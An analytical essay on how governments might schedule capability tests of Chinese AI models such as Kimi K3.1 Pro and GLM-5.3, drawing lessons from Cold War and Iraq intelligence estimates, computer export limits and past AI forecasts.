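Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, three months after the K3 assessment. K3 had solved 33.3% of tasks on the company's own test of hacking ability, and K3.1 Pro solved 81%. Moonshot says it removed hacking-related material from the training data to limit misuse. A version trained with that material solved 90.5%.

Moonshot's 81% cannot be compared with the leading American models' 76% on ExploitBench, even though K3 scored about a third on both tests. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes Moonshot's test as a set of recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel and Node.js. The model receives the source code and a short hint, has three attempts, and succeeds only if it achieves arbitrary code execution, whereas ExploitBench gives marks for partial progress. K3 achieved a full exploit about a third of the time on Moonshot's test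 but never on ExploitBench, so Moonshot's tasks must be considerably easier for it.

The scores can be compared because they come from one test. Moonshot also scored DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash at 85.7%. All four scores are multiples of 1/21, so the test probably has 21 tasks. On that count, K3 solved 7, K3.1 Pro 17, V4.1-Flash 18 and the unfiltered version 19. The jump from 7 to 17 is too large to be luck. The two-task difference between the filtered and unfiltered versions could easily be luck, so the test is weak evidence that removing the data made the model less able to hack.

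An official test now supports the jump. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, found that K3.1 Pro matched an Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Neither model completed the hardest network. K3 attacked a different network in July, so nobody knows how many more of that network's 32 steps K3.1 Pro would complete. But officials who relied on the July finding that Moonshot's best model was far behind would have been wrong by November, when Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights, 100 days after K3's.

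A government that assesses a base model once and ignores its minor updates will miss gains from later training. Maier reports that Moonshot's K3.1 Pro builds on the same base as K3 and differs mainly in having much more reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Its hacking ability rose with that training, although nobody had set out to teach it, because the coding data included security problems. GLM-5.3 also keeps the design of GLM-5.2 and adds more training, according to SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026). AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that by late October GLM-5.3 had completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open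 model.

### Four possible schedules

CAISI has so far assessed Chinese models one release at a time, and NIST's list of its publications shows no fixed timetable. Governments could instead test on set dates, test when a model crosses some threshold, or continuously run the same tests on every leading model.

Testing on set dates makes the work predictable, so staff can prepare new tests in advance and run them on every model under the same conditions, and the results do not favour whichever release made the news. But it also delays testing. If CAISI had tested on the first day of each quarter, it would have started on K3 after 77 days and on K3.1 Pro after 70. Over the six releases since November 2025, testing would have begun about 56 days after the announcement on average, whereas officials published results after about 25. Quarterly testing would also have missed all three periods between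 a model's announcement and the release of its weights.

Testing by release is the only one of these schedules designed to meet those deadlines, but it makes the testers' workload depend on when rival companies release models. Moonshot announced K3 eight days after CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2, and Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 three weeks after the K3 results. An agency that plans to respond within a week needs staff and chips on standby, or it has to drop other work. Running one copy of a model as large as K3 takes at least 16 of Nvidia's advanced chips. The agency also has to decide which releases count. A version number like 3.1 suggests a small update, so a busy agency might well have skipped that release.

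A threshold saves effort by selecting which models to test, but both obvious kinds would have failed this year. A trigger based on pretraining compute would have missed K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3, because their gains came after pretraining. It also depends on figures that Moonshot does not publish. A trigger based on capability, which some would also use for regulation, requires someone to measure the capability first. Relying on developers for that is risky. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest hacking ability of any open model at release, but Z.ai had reported no hacking results. Officials could run a short screening test themselves with little effort, but it would miss any danger they had not thought to screen for, and its results can go out of date as quickly as the K3 result did.

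UK AISI has come closest to continuous tracking. It has followed models' hacking ability since 2023 and keeps 70 older tasks in use so that it can compare new models with old ones. Five attempts at each task and ten runs on one simulated network use at most about 1.9 billion tokens, which at UK AISI's estimated prices comes to about $900 for GLM-5.2 and $1,600 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. Most of the expense is staff, who have to build harder tests because leading models eventually solve the old ones. By July the best models were completing The Last Ones, a simulated network, in most attempts, and the December comparison used new networks. Each replacement makes it harder to compare results over time. UK AISI also warns that its results do not measure abilities other than hacking.

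| Schedule | Main cost | Likely misses |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly calendar | Steady staff time, easy to plan | Models that appear just after a test date, and the period before weights come out |
| Each major release | Staff and chips on standby for dates that rivals choose | Slow-to-find behaviour, neglected subjects, updates that look minor |
| Compute or capability trigger | Low, apart from screening tests | Gains from later training, abilities that developers do not report |
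| Continuous tracking | Permanent staff and a supply of new tests | Abilities outside the tracked subjects, and comparisons over time when tests change |

Continuous tracking can also give warning before a rival releases anything. In April 2026 UK AISI found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever measured. By July it had estimated that open models were four to seven months behind. Together, these findings implied that an open model would reach similar abilities between August and November 2026. UK AISI cautioned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat the spring's jumps, but they did so within that period. Fasano and colleagues judged in September that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks as Mythos Preview could, and K3.1 Pro followed in November.

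Hospitals and banks got the most time to prepare from the test of American models, which officials can often examine with the developer's help. Defenders who began work in April had at least four months before GLM-5.3's weights were released, while those who waited for its official assessment began about three weeks after the release.

A quick test before the weights come out is still worth running, because a rival's model may be closer behind than usual. K3 was not, at least in hacking, and the agencies established that in a week. The test's omissions were reasonable for a first look, provided that a fuller test followed once the weights were public, as UK AISI planned for K3. Later versions of the same model need the same treatment, even when the developer calls them upgrades. The agencies could set the minimum tests now instead of choosing them in the week of a release.

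## How agencies revised their estimates after earlier surprises

When new test results contradict an estimate, someone has to decide which part of the estimate was wrong. American intelligence agencies faced that decision several times during and after the Cold War, and enough of their papers are now public to trace what they believed, what surprised them and what they changed. In most of these cases, they had estimated what a rival could build based on the materials and equipment it seemed to have, much as governments now judge AI developers by their chips.

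### The Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Five days earlier, the CIA had repeated its view that the most probable date was mid-1953. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces that forecast back to October 1946, when the agency's Office of Reports and Estimates (ORE) had very little evidence and expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. In December 1947, ORE thought a bomb before 1953 was doubtful. By July 1948, it had settled on mid-1953, with mid-1950 as the earliest possible date. These later forecasts were more precise than the 1946 one but less accurate.

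ORE based its estimate mainly on a Soviet shortage of uranium, because its analysts could see almost nothing of the Soviet programme itself. The United States had nearly all the high-grade ore, which is at least half uranium, while Soviet ore often contained only 1–2%. The United States and Britain had taken control of sources elsewhere, and Western export controls covered equipment for processing uranium. In March 1948 the analysts concluded that Soviet plants were running close to capacity for lack of laboratory equipment, which assumed that the export controls were working. British intelligence relied on the same shortage and forecast a bomb by January 1951, so the rough agreement between the two allies was weaker evidence than it seemed.

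The CIA had received better evidence in December 1946, when a chemical engineer at Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that his plant was making very pure calcium, which chemists can use to separate uranium metal from ore. Within weeks the plant was shipping 30 tons a month, when the whole United States produced 3–5 tons a year. Only a nuclear programme could use so much calcium of that purity. The CIA calculated that this supply could yield up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, and wartime aerial photographs of the plant supported the engineer's figures.

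In June 1947 analysts compared the calcium evidence with their estimate of Soviet ore, about 2,700 tons in stock and in the ground, and concluded that the ore could not support a programme as large as the calcium implied. They kept the ore estimate and discounted the calcium. But the ore estimate came from prewar geological surveys, and Soviet miners were already working deposits in the Urals that Western analysts had no direct evidence of.

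A year later, in July 1948, ORE told President Truman that Soviet reserves were larger than it had supposed. It raised its estimate of how fast the Soviet Union could expand a stockpile of bombs but did not change its estimated date for the first bomb. The same memorandum, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, reported that the highest Soviet authority had been "seriously disturbed by the lack of progress" in 1947, which presumably made a late date easier to believe.

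The analysts also based their worst case on the American project. If Soviet scientists worked as fast as the Americans had, they could have a bomb in January 1950 at the earliest. But the Soviet Union was repeating work that the Americans had already done. It had help from captured German scientists, a published American account of the project and spies inside it, and it knew that a bomb would work. Burr (2009) says that the spying alone saved a year or two. ORE did not believe that the spying had helped, and the CIA still held that view in July 1950, five months after British police had arrested the physicist Klaus Fuchs for passing on atomic secrets.

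The United States detected the test because the armed forces had started looking for one without waiting for ORE's date. In 1947 General Eisenhower, then the Army's chief of staff, told the Army Air Force to build a system to detect nuclear explosions abroad. On 3 September 1949 a weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska caught radioactive dust on its filters. The system's previous 111 alerts had all had natural causes. Laboratories found that the dust came from a plutonium bomb and dated the explosion to within a few days. On 20 September a panel of leading scientists endorsed the finding, and on the same day ORE issued a paper that again gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. Truman announced the test three days later.

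On 29 September Willard Machle, who ran the CIA's scientific intelligence, wrote to the director about an "almost total failure of conventional intelligence" and blamed ore estimates based entirely on prewar geology. The director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, was less frank with Congress in October, when he described an "error of a few months". He was counting from mid-1950, the earliest date in the estimate, but the error was nearly four years when counted from the most probable date. The government dissolved the Office of Reports and Estimates (ORE) at the end of 1950, partly because of this failure.

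The Air Force had meanwhile overestimated Soviet capabilities. In early October, five weeks after the test, its intelligence staff judged that the Soviet Union could already deliver atomic weapons to the north-western United States. The staff had inferred this, since the dust on the filters proved only that one explosion had occurred. According to Burr, Soviet forces could have delivered very few bombs even at the end of 1951, and large-scale production started only in 1953. Burr also says the test was one cause of NSC 68, a government paper of April 1950 that called for massive military spending.

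### The bomber gap and the missile gap

At an air display in 1955, the Soviet air force seems to have flown the same 10 new bombers past the reviewing stand several times in different formations. Western observers thought they had seen at least 20, which could mean a fleet of up to 40, allowing for aircraft under repair. The CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* traces a series of overestimates of Soviet bomber production to this display.

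Something similar happened with intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) after October 1957, when the Soviet Union used a rocket designed as an ICBM to launch the Sputnik satellite. American estimates of the Soviet missile force rose. Analysts assumed that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred ICBMs as soon as practicable, but they had no good way of counting launchers. The national estimate for 1960, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, followed "an extensive re-examination of all available evidence". Reading the same evidence again did not bring the agencies together. CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) records the forecasts of that year:

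| Agency | ICBMs on launchers, mid-1961 | ICBMs on launchers, mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| CIA | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force | 200 | 700 |

The Air Force had the highest estimate and the most to gain from a larger American missile force. The National Security Agency's *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960* (1981), a recollection by one of its employees, describes newspaper reports that the Soviet Union had hundreds of operational launchers. John Kennedy made the "missile gap" a major issue in the 1960 election.

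By June 1961 the official estimate of Soviet long-range missile strength was 50 to 100, according to John D. Gresham, writing for the Warfare History Network. In September the agencies cut it to between 10 and 25, so the CIA's forecast from the previous year had been 6 to 15 times too high. *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) announced the cut, but censors have removed most of its description of the evidence. The main source was photographs from satellites, which had first returned usable film in August 1960. Gresham says some intelligence also came from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who spied for the West.

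The September document is a good example of how to revise an estimate. It explained why the old figure had been wrong. The first Soviet ICBM worked well but was too cumbersome to deploy widely, so in about 1958 Soviet leaders had probably decided to build only a few and wait for a smaller model. The analysts also used this explanation to forecast the number of launchers in mid-1963. They started from 10 to 25 launchers and added eight for each complex they thought was under construction or about to start, which gave a total of about 75 with eight new complexes and about 125 with twelve. The forecast was easy to update because each further complex would add eight launchers.

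The analysts also acknowledged that their photographs covered a little more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be, and they declined to give any figure beyond mid-1963. Many suspected sites turned out to have no missiles, and two of the five complexes they had found were in places nobody had suspected. They kept the estimates that the new evidence supported. Their figure of 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within range of Europe, stayed almost the same, although they no longer believed that these missiles moved around with mobile units.

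The Air Force's intelligence chief dissented, estimating that the Soviet Union had about 50 launchers and would have about 250 by mid-1963. He argued that it must have deployed its first ICBM in substantial numbers, because the missile had been available early and had tested well. He had cut the Air Force's figure for 1961 by three-quarters but kept the underlying assumption that a rival will deploy any weapon that works.

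US intelligence agencies corrected their estimates of Soviet missiles almost four years after Sputnik, but only 13 months after the first satellite film. In the meantime, the head of the Strategic Air Command was pressing for about 10,000 Minuteman missiles, ten times as many as the United States eventually built. The 1961 correction did not go too far, since the true number was probably at the bottom of the new range or below it. But later forecasts were often too low. In 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter compared forecasts from the 1960s with what followed and found that most underestimated the number of missiles the Soviet Union went on to build.

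### Iraq's old machines

In November 1990, two months before the Gulf War, American agencies judged that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. They had detected no formal, coordinated programme, according to the *Case Study* of Iraq written after the 2003 invasion by the WMD Commission, a presidential panel. After the Gulf War, inspectors found a programme with an estimated 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers. *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (Davis and Kay, 1992), written by two members of the inspection teams, put Iraq 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb.

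Iraq's main method of enriching uranium was electromagnetic separation. A machine called a calutron fires a beam of uranium ions through a strong magnetic field, which bends the paths of the lighter ions more sharply, so the uranium needed for a bomb lands apart from the rest. The United States used calutrons during the Second World War and abandoned them once it had a better process. Western experts then considered the method obsolete, and nobody was looking for it.

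Iraqi engineers started from unclassified American data and added microprocessors, fibre optics and computer-controlled manufacturing. They designed the machines to run 55% of the time, which is high for a process that has to stop after each batch. Davis and Kay consider the failure to allow for such gains an important reason for the misjudgement. The analysts had rated the method by its 1945 performance and left out more than four decades of progress in the supporting technology. Of these cases, this one is most like a surprise about AI efficiency.

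When the bombing started, Iraq was running only 8 of the 70 separators planned for its main plant, at Tarmiya, and one that the inspectors studied was available 15–25% of the time. At full output the plant would have made 15–30 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year, enough for one or two bombs. Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, also rejects the label "obsolete", noting that modern computers and magnets can transform the process if the builder does not much care about cost. A government that wants a bomb may not care much about cost.

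Trade controls seem to have influenced Iraq's choice of method. Iraqi officials told inspectors that they had decided against gaseous diffusion, another way to enrich uranium, partly because they could not buy the equipment without attracting attention. Calutrons required nothing that was controlled. Iraq ordered the largest iron parts from Europe in rough form to hide their purpose, then finished them at home. Officials who monitored purchases of controlled equipment were therefore watching the methods that Iraq was less likely to use.

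The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had been inspecting Iraq throughout, but its job was to check the nuclear material that Iraq declared. Inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre twice a year, and the declared areas covered little more than a quarter of the site. The agency also had a policy of not working with intelligence services. After the war the Security Council gave its inspectors the right to go anywhere in Iraq, and governments passed them intelligence.

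Inspectors found the programme in less than eight weeks. The first team, in May 1991, noticed that Tarmiya, which Iraq claimed was a transformer factory, had a far larger electricity supply than such a factory would need. Veterans of the American calutron programme studied the team's photographs, and a defector described the project. Reconnaissance photographs also showed Iraqi crews digging up and moving large discs, which turned out to be magnets. The IAEA told its member states that Iraqi officials had removed equipment even after the chief inspector ordered them to leave it in place. Iraq declared the programme on 7 July.

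The IAEA then slowly changed its methods worldwide. In 1997, six years after the surprise, its board approved the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit undeclared sites and take environmental samples in countries that accept it.

American intelligence agencies mainly became more suspicious. For most of the 1990s this did little harm. In 1997 they thought Iraq would need five to seven years to make enough material for a weapon, and admitted they did not know whether it had started. In 2001 they learned Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA concluded that the tubes were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. Specialists at the Energy Department thought they were for rockets, and the tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets Iraq had declared in 1996. During 2002 analysts worried that they might face "a surprise similar to the one in 1991".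 That October most agencies judged with moderate confidence that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. Post-war investigators found that Iraq had ended the programme in 1991.

The WMD Commission considers the analysts' initial suspicion reasonable, given Iraq's record of deception, but blames them for coming to treat it as a presumption. They began to require evidence that Iraq had no weapons, and when they found some, they treated it as a sign of concealment. When Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, the CIA called the rockets a cover story. The Commission writes that analysts had by then "erected a theory that almost could not be disproved". It found no evidence that political pressure had changed their judgements, but it did not examine how politicians used those judgements.

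The IAEA and the CIA had suffered the same surprise in 1991, and the CIA had resolved never to be fooled again. When IAEA inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002, they correctly concluded that the aluminium tubes were probably for rockets. The CIA, which did not have inspectors on the ground, was wrong about them.

### Limits on fast computers

American limits on exporting fast computers failed without any one dramatic event. In the 1990s the government required licences to sell China, Russia and some other countries any computer above a set speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Officials assumed that ordinary computers would stay well below the limit and that only a few companies could make anything faster.

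Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, proposed a way to tell whether such a limit still made sense. A useful limit has to lie between a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the speed that buyers can obtain anyway, because machines that fast are too common and too easy to move to be tracked. The ceiling is the speed that important military work requires. If the floor rises above the ceiling, no limit is useful. They put the floor at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS and expected it to reach about 7,000 by 1997. In early 1996 the government set its limit for civilian buyers in countries such as China at 7,000.

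Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), reviewed that decision in 1998. They found that the study had offered little evidence for its floor, and that the government had never analysed what countries of concern could do with computers as fast as those it was now allowing. Officials had used only half of the method, because they knew roughly what they could no longer stop but had not asked which military uses they still needed to stop.

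US officials kept raising the limit on computer exports as ordinary machines improved. By early 2002 it was 190,000 MTOPS, 27 times the 1996 limit, having doubled about every 15 months. The measure was also failing, because it rated single machines and buyers could link many small computers into a powerful cluster. GAO called the measure outdated in 2000, but the Commerce Department did not replace it until April 2006. The new measure, adjusted peak performance, gave different weights to different types of processor.

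This case bears more directly on compute thresholds than the others do. Limits in MTOPS and FLOP both go out of date as technology improves, and officials can argue over either number for years without asking what it is meant to prevent. But the computer limit went out of date because fast machines became common, so officials could track what was widely available by checking shops and catalogues. Regulators have no such source for a training threshold, which goes out of date because each FLOP achieves more.

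### The record of AI forecasts

AI forecasts have mostly been too slow, including the predictions of China's lag described earlier. The most useful recent scoring is *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), which compares 18 months of forecasts with events. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, includes his own forecasts, some of which scored poorly.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
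|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd 32%, higher than most | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | Todd 23%, well above average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Most forecasters 3 hours, Todd 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
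| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | Most forecasters 4% | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median AI researcher about 2054 | Apparently September 2026 |

Superforecasters (the people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) and the general public were the furthest behind. AI experts were closer but still underestimated the pace. Leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and what they expected in six months took six to 18. Todd also cites an estimate that events have moved 70–90% as fast as described in *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers considered extreme when it came out in 2025. The last row of the table comes from a December 2024 survey that asked more than 1,000 researchers about unsolved problems such as the Millennium Prize problems. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of those in September 2026, almost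 three decades ahead of the median forecast, though formal validation could take several years.

Todd argued in 2025 that very advanced AI might arrive by 2030, so he has a reason to conclude that the sceptics were wrong. But other scorers reached the same conclusion on different questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that experts and superforecasters had both underestimated progress on three older tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. However, Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and his revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 may prove too high.

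The 421 people scored in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* did much better. They answered a survey around the start of 2025, and their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of that year was 40%, against a result of 40.7%. They were also nearly exact on a set of machine-learning research tasks. Their forecasts were slightly too high for fixing software bugs (88% against an actual 81%) and too low for using a computer (60% against 73%) and hacking competitions (62% against 82%). They were an unusual sample, since three-quarters had some experience in AI and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. They were also forecasting only a year ahead.

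Yet even these forecasters expected the annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach only $16 billion by the end of 2025, and it reached $30.4 billion. Many had assumed that revenue would grow two- or threefold, as it had before, but it grew almost fivefold. On the question security officials would have cared about most, the forecasters gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could help someone make biological or similar weapons, and OpenAI raised it.

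Todd gives two reasons for his misses. The first is that progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend would last. He often put his forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. This was a reasonable hedge, and one outcome cannot show that it was a mistake. But the forecast would be wrong whichever trend held, so he needed to revise it soon. He says he had done so by the end of 2025, and that his forecasts were more accurate from then on.

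The other reason is that equal gains in percentage points don't represent equal progress. On tests like these, a rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. It helps to use the odds of success, as CAISI does when it compares models. FrontierMath scores rose from 2% in late 2024 to 40.7% a year later. If the odds had kept growing at the same rate, the score would have been about 90% by the end of September 2026, close to the actual 94%. Adding the same number of percentage points each month would have given about 70%.

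However, the calculation depends heavily on where the trend starts. OpenAI announced a score of 24% for its o3 model in December 2024, just after the 2% figure. Someone who treated o3 as a one-time jump and measured growth from there would have expected only about 55% by September 2026. Forecasters had to decide whether the latest surprise was part of the trend, as governments did after DeepSeek's R1.

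### New evidence and new alarm

Every one of these surprises led to some change of view. The useful changes and the harmful ones began in different ways.

| Case | Assumption that failed | Time to a sound correction | Error after the surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet bomb | Scarce ore and export controls would slow the programme | 1 month | The Air Force exaggerated Soviet striking power within 5 weeks |
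| Missile gap | The Soviet Union would mass-produce its first ICBM | 4 years after Sputnik, 13 months after the first satellite film | Forecasts later in the 1960s were too low |
| Iraq | Calutrons were obsolete, and a large programme would have been visible | 8 weeks for the facts, 6 years for new inspection rules | Agencies reported a revived programme in 2002 |
| Fast computers | Ordinary machines would stay below the limit | 10 years to replace the measure | None as clear as the others |
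| Todd's AI forecasts | Progress would partly return to its old pace | About 9 months | Possibly the revenue forecast for 2026 |

The good corrections came from evidence that could have supported either conclusion. Before the Air Force's filters caught the Soviet test, they had produced 111 alarms that analysts recognised as false. Satellite photographs of many suspected missile sites showed nothing there. Inspectors at Tarmiya could have found a transformer factory. By contrast, the Soviet air force arranged the 1955 display, which could only leave observers more worried or no better informed. Newspaper reports of hundreds of missile launchers added to the alarm but contained no new count.

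New evidence alone is not enough, however. American agencies had samples of Iraq's aluminium tubes, which was more physical evidence than they had about most of the country's activities. The tubes could have been for rockets or centrifuges, but analysts who already expected a hidden programme read them as proof of one. The Bitterfeld calcium was strong evidence, but analysts set it aside because it contradicted their figure for ore. In both cases the agency had stopped questioning an assumption, which produced an underestimate in 1947 and an overestimate in 2002.

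Changing a number is also easier than changing the assumption that produced it. In 1948 ORE raised its figure for Soviet uranium but left the date alone. In 1961 the Air Force cut its count of missiles but kept its theory of why there had to be many. The Commerce Department kept raising its computer limit while the measure behind it was failing. Machle's memo and the missile estimate of September 1961 identified the mistaken belief, which improved the next forecast as well as the current one. BIS has corrected its chip controls several times in recent years, but most of the corrections have closed particular gaps, so they look more like changes to a number than changes to an assumption.

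Agencies were also poor judges of their own records. Hillenkoetter chose the end of his range that made the error look small. The Energy Department and the State Department's intelligence bureau had been right about the tubes but were in the minority. Scoring is harder to distort when outsiders do it, or when the same people do it on the same questions at fixed intervals. The Forecasting Research Institute has begun to do this with its expert panel, and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the first time it repeated a question from its original survey of summer 2025.

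These cases are a biased sample, because historians write about intelligence failures far more often than about forecasts that were roughly right. They don't show that agencies usually miss by years, and they are little help in estimating how often alarms are justified. A government that learned only from 2002 would react too slowly to a warning like the one from Bitterfeld.

### Where AI is different

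During the Cold War, weapons were hidden and their inputs were partly visible, but for AI the reverse is often true. Anyone can download Kimi K3 and test it, while the number and location of the chips that Moonshot used remain in dispute. Governments can measure a released model's abilities much more directly than the CIA could count Soviet missiles, but they learn less about the programme behind it. Dust from the 1949 test revealed what kind of bomb the Soviet Union had built, and a model's weights similarly reveal its design, but they reveal almost nothing about how much compute the developer spent on failed experiments.

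A nuclear test is also a clear event. The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, which proved the forecast of a first test in 1953 wrong. AI abilities increase gradually, and analysts choose the tests, so CAISI and DeepSeek could evaluate the same model in the spring of 2026 and report lags of eight months and two months respectively. An agency that wants to defend its old estimate will usually find a benchmark that supports it.

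Rivals' intentions also matter less for AI. Much of the supposed missile gap came from analysts confusing what Soviet factories could build with what Soviet leaders had decided to build. Moonshot and DeepSeek plainly want the strongest models they can make, and they release them within weeks of finishing. Analysts are therefore less likely to overestimate a rival because it has chosen to hold back, at least for companies that publish their models. That risk could return if Chinese laboratories start keeping their best models private.

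AI methods also spread faster than nuclear technology. The Soviet bomb test in 1949 did not give any other country a bomb, and a country that wanted to copy Iraq's calutrons would have had to build the magnets. When a developer releases an open-weight model, everyone with enough chips to run it gains the same ability that day. An agency that took 13 months to correct its estimate, as American intelligence did after the first satellite photographs, would finish long after the model had spread.

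The biggest difference is that a good estimate of AI capability goes out of date sooner. In 1961 analysts assumed a new missile complex would take about 18 months to build, so they could forecast the Soviet force nearly two years ahead from photographs of sites under construction. The July 2026 test of Kimi K3 was careful and, as far as anyone knows, correct, but Kimi K3 remained Moonshot's best model for only three months afterward.
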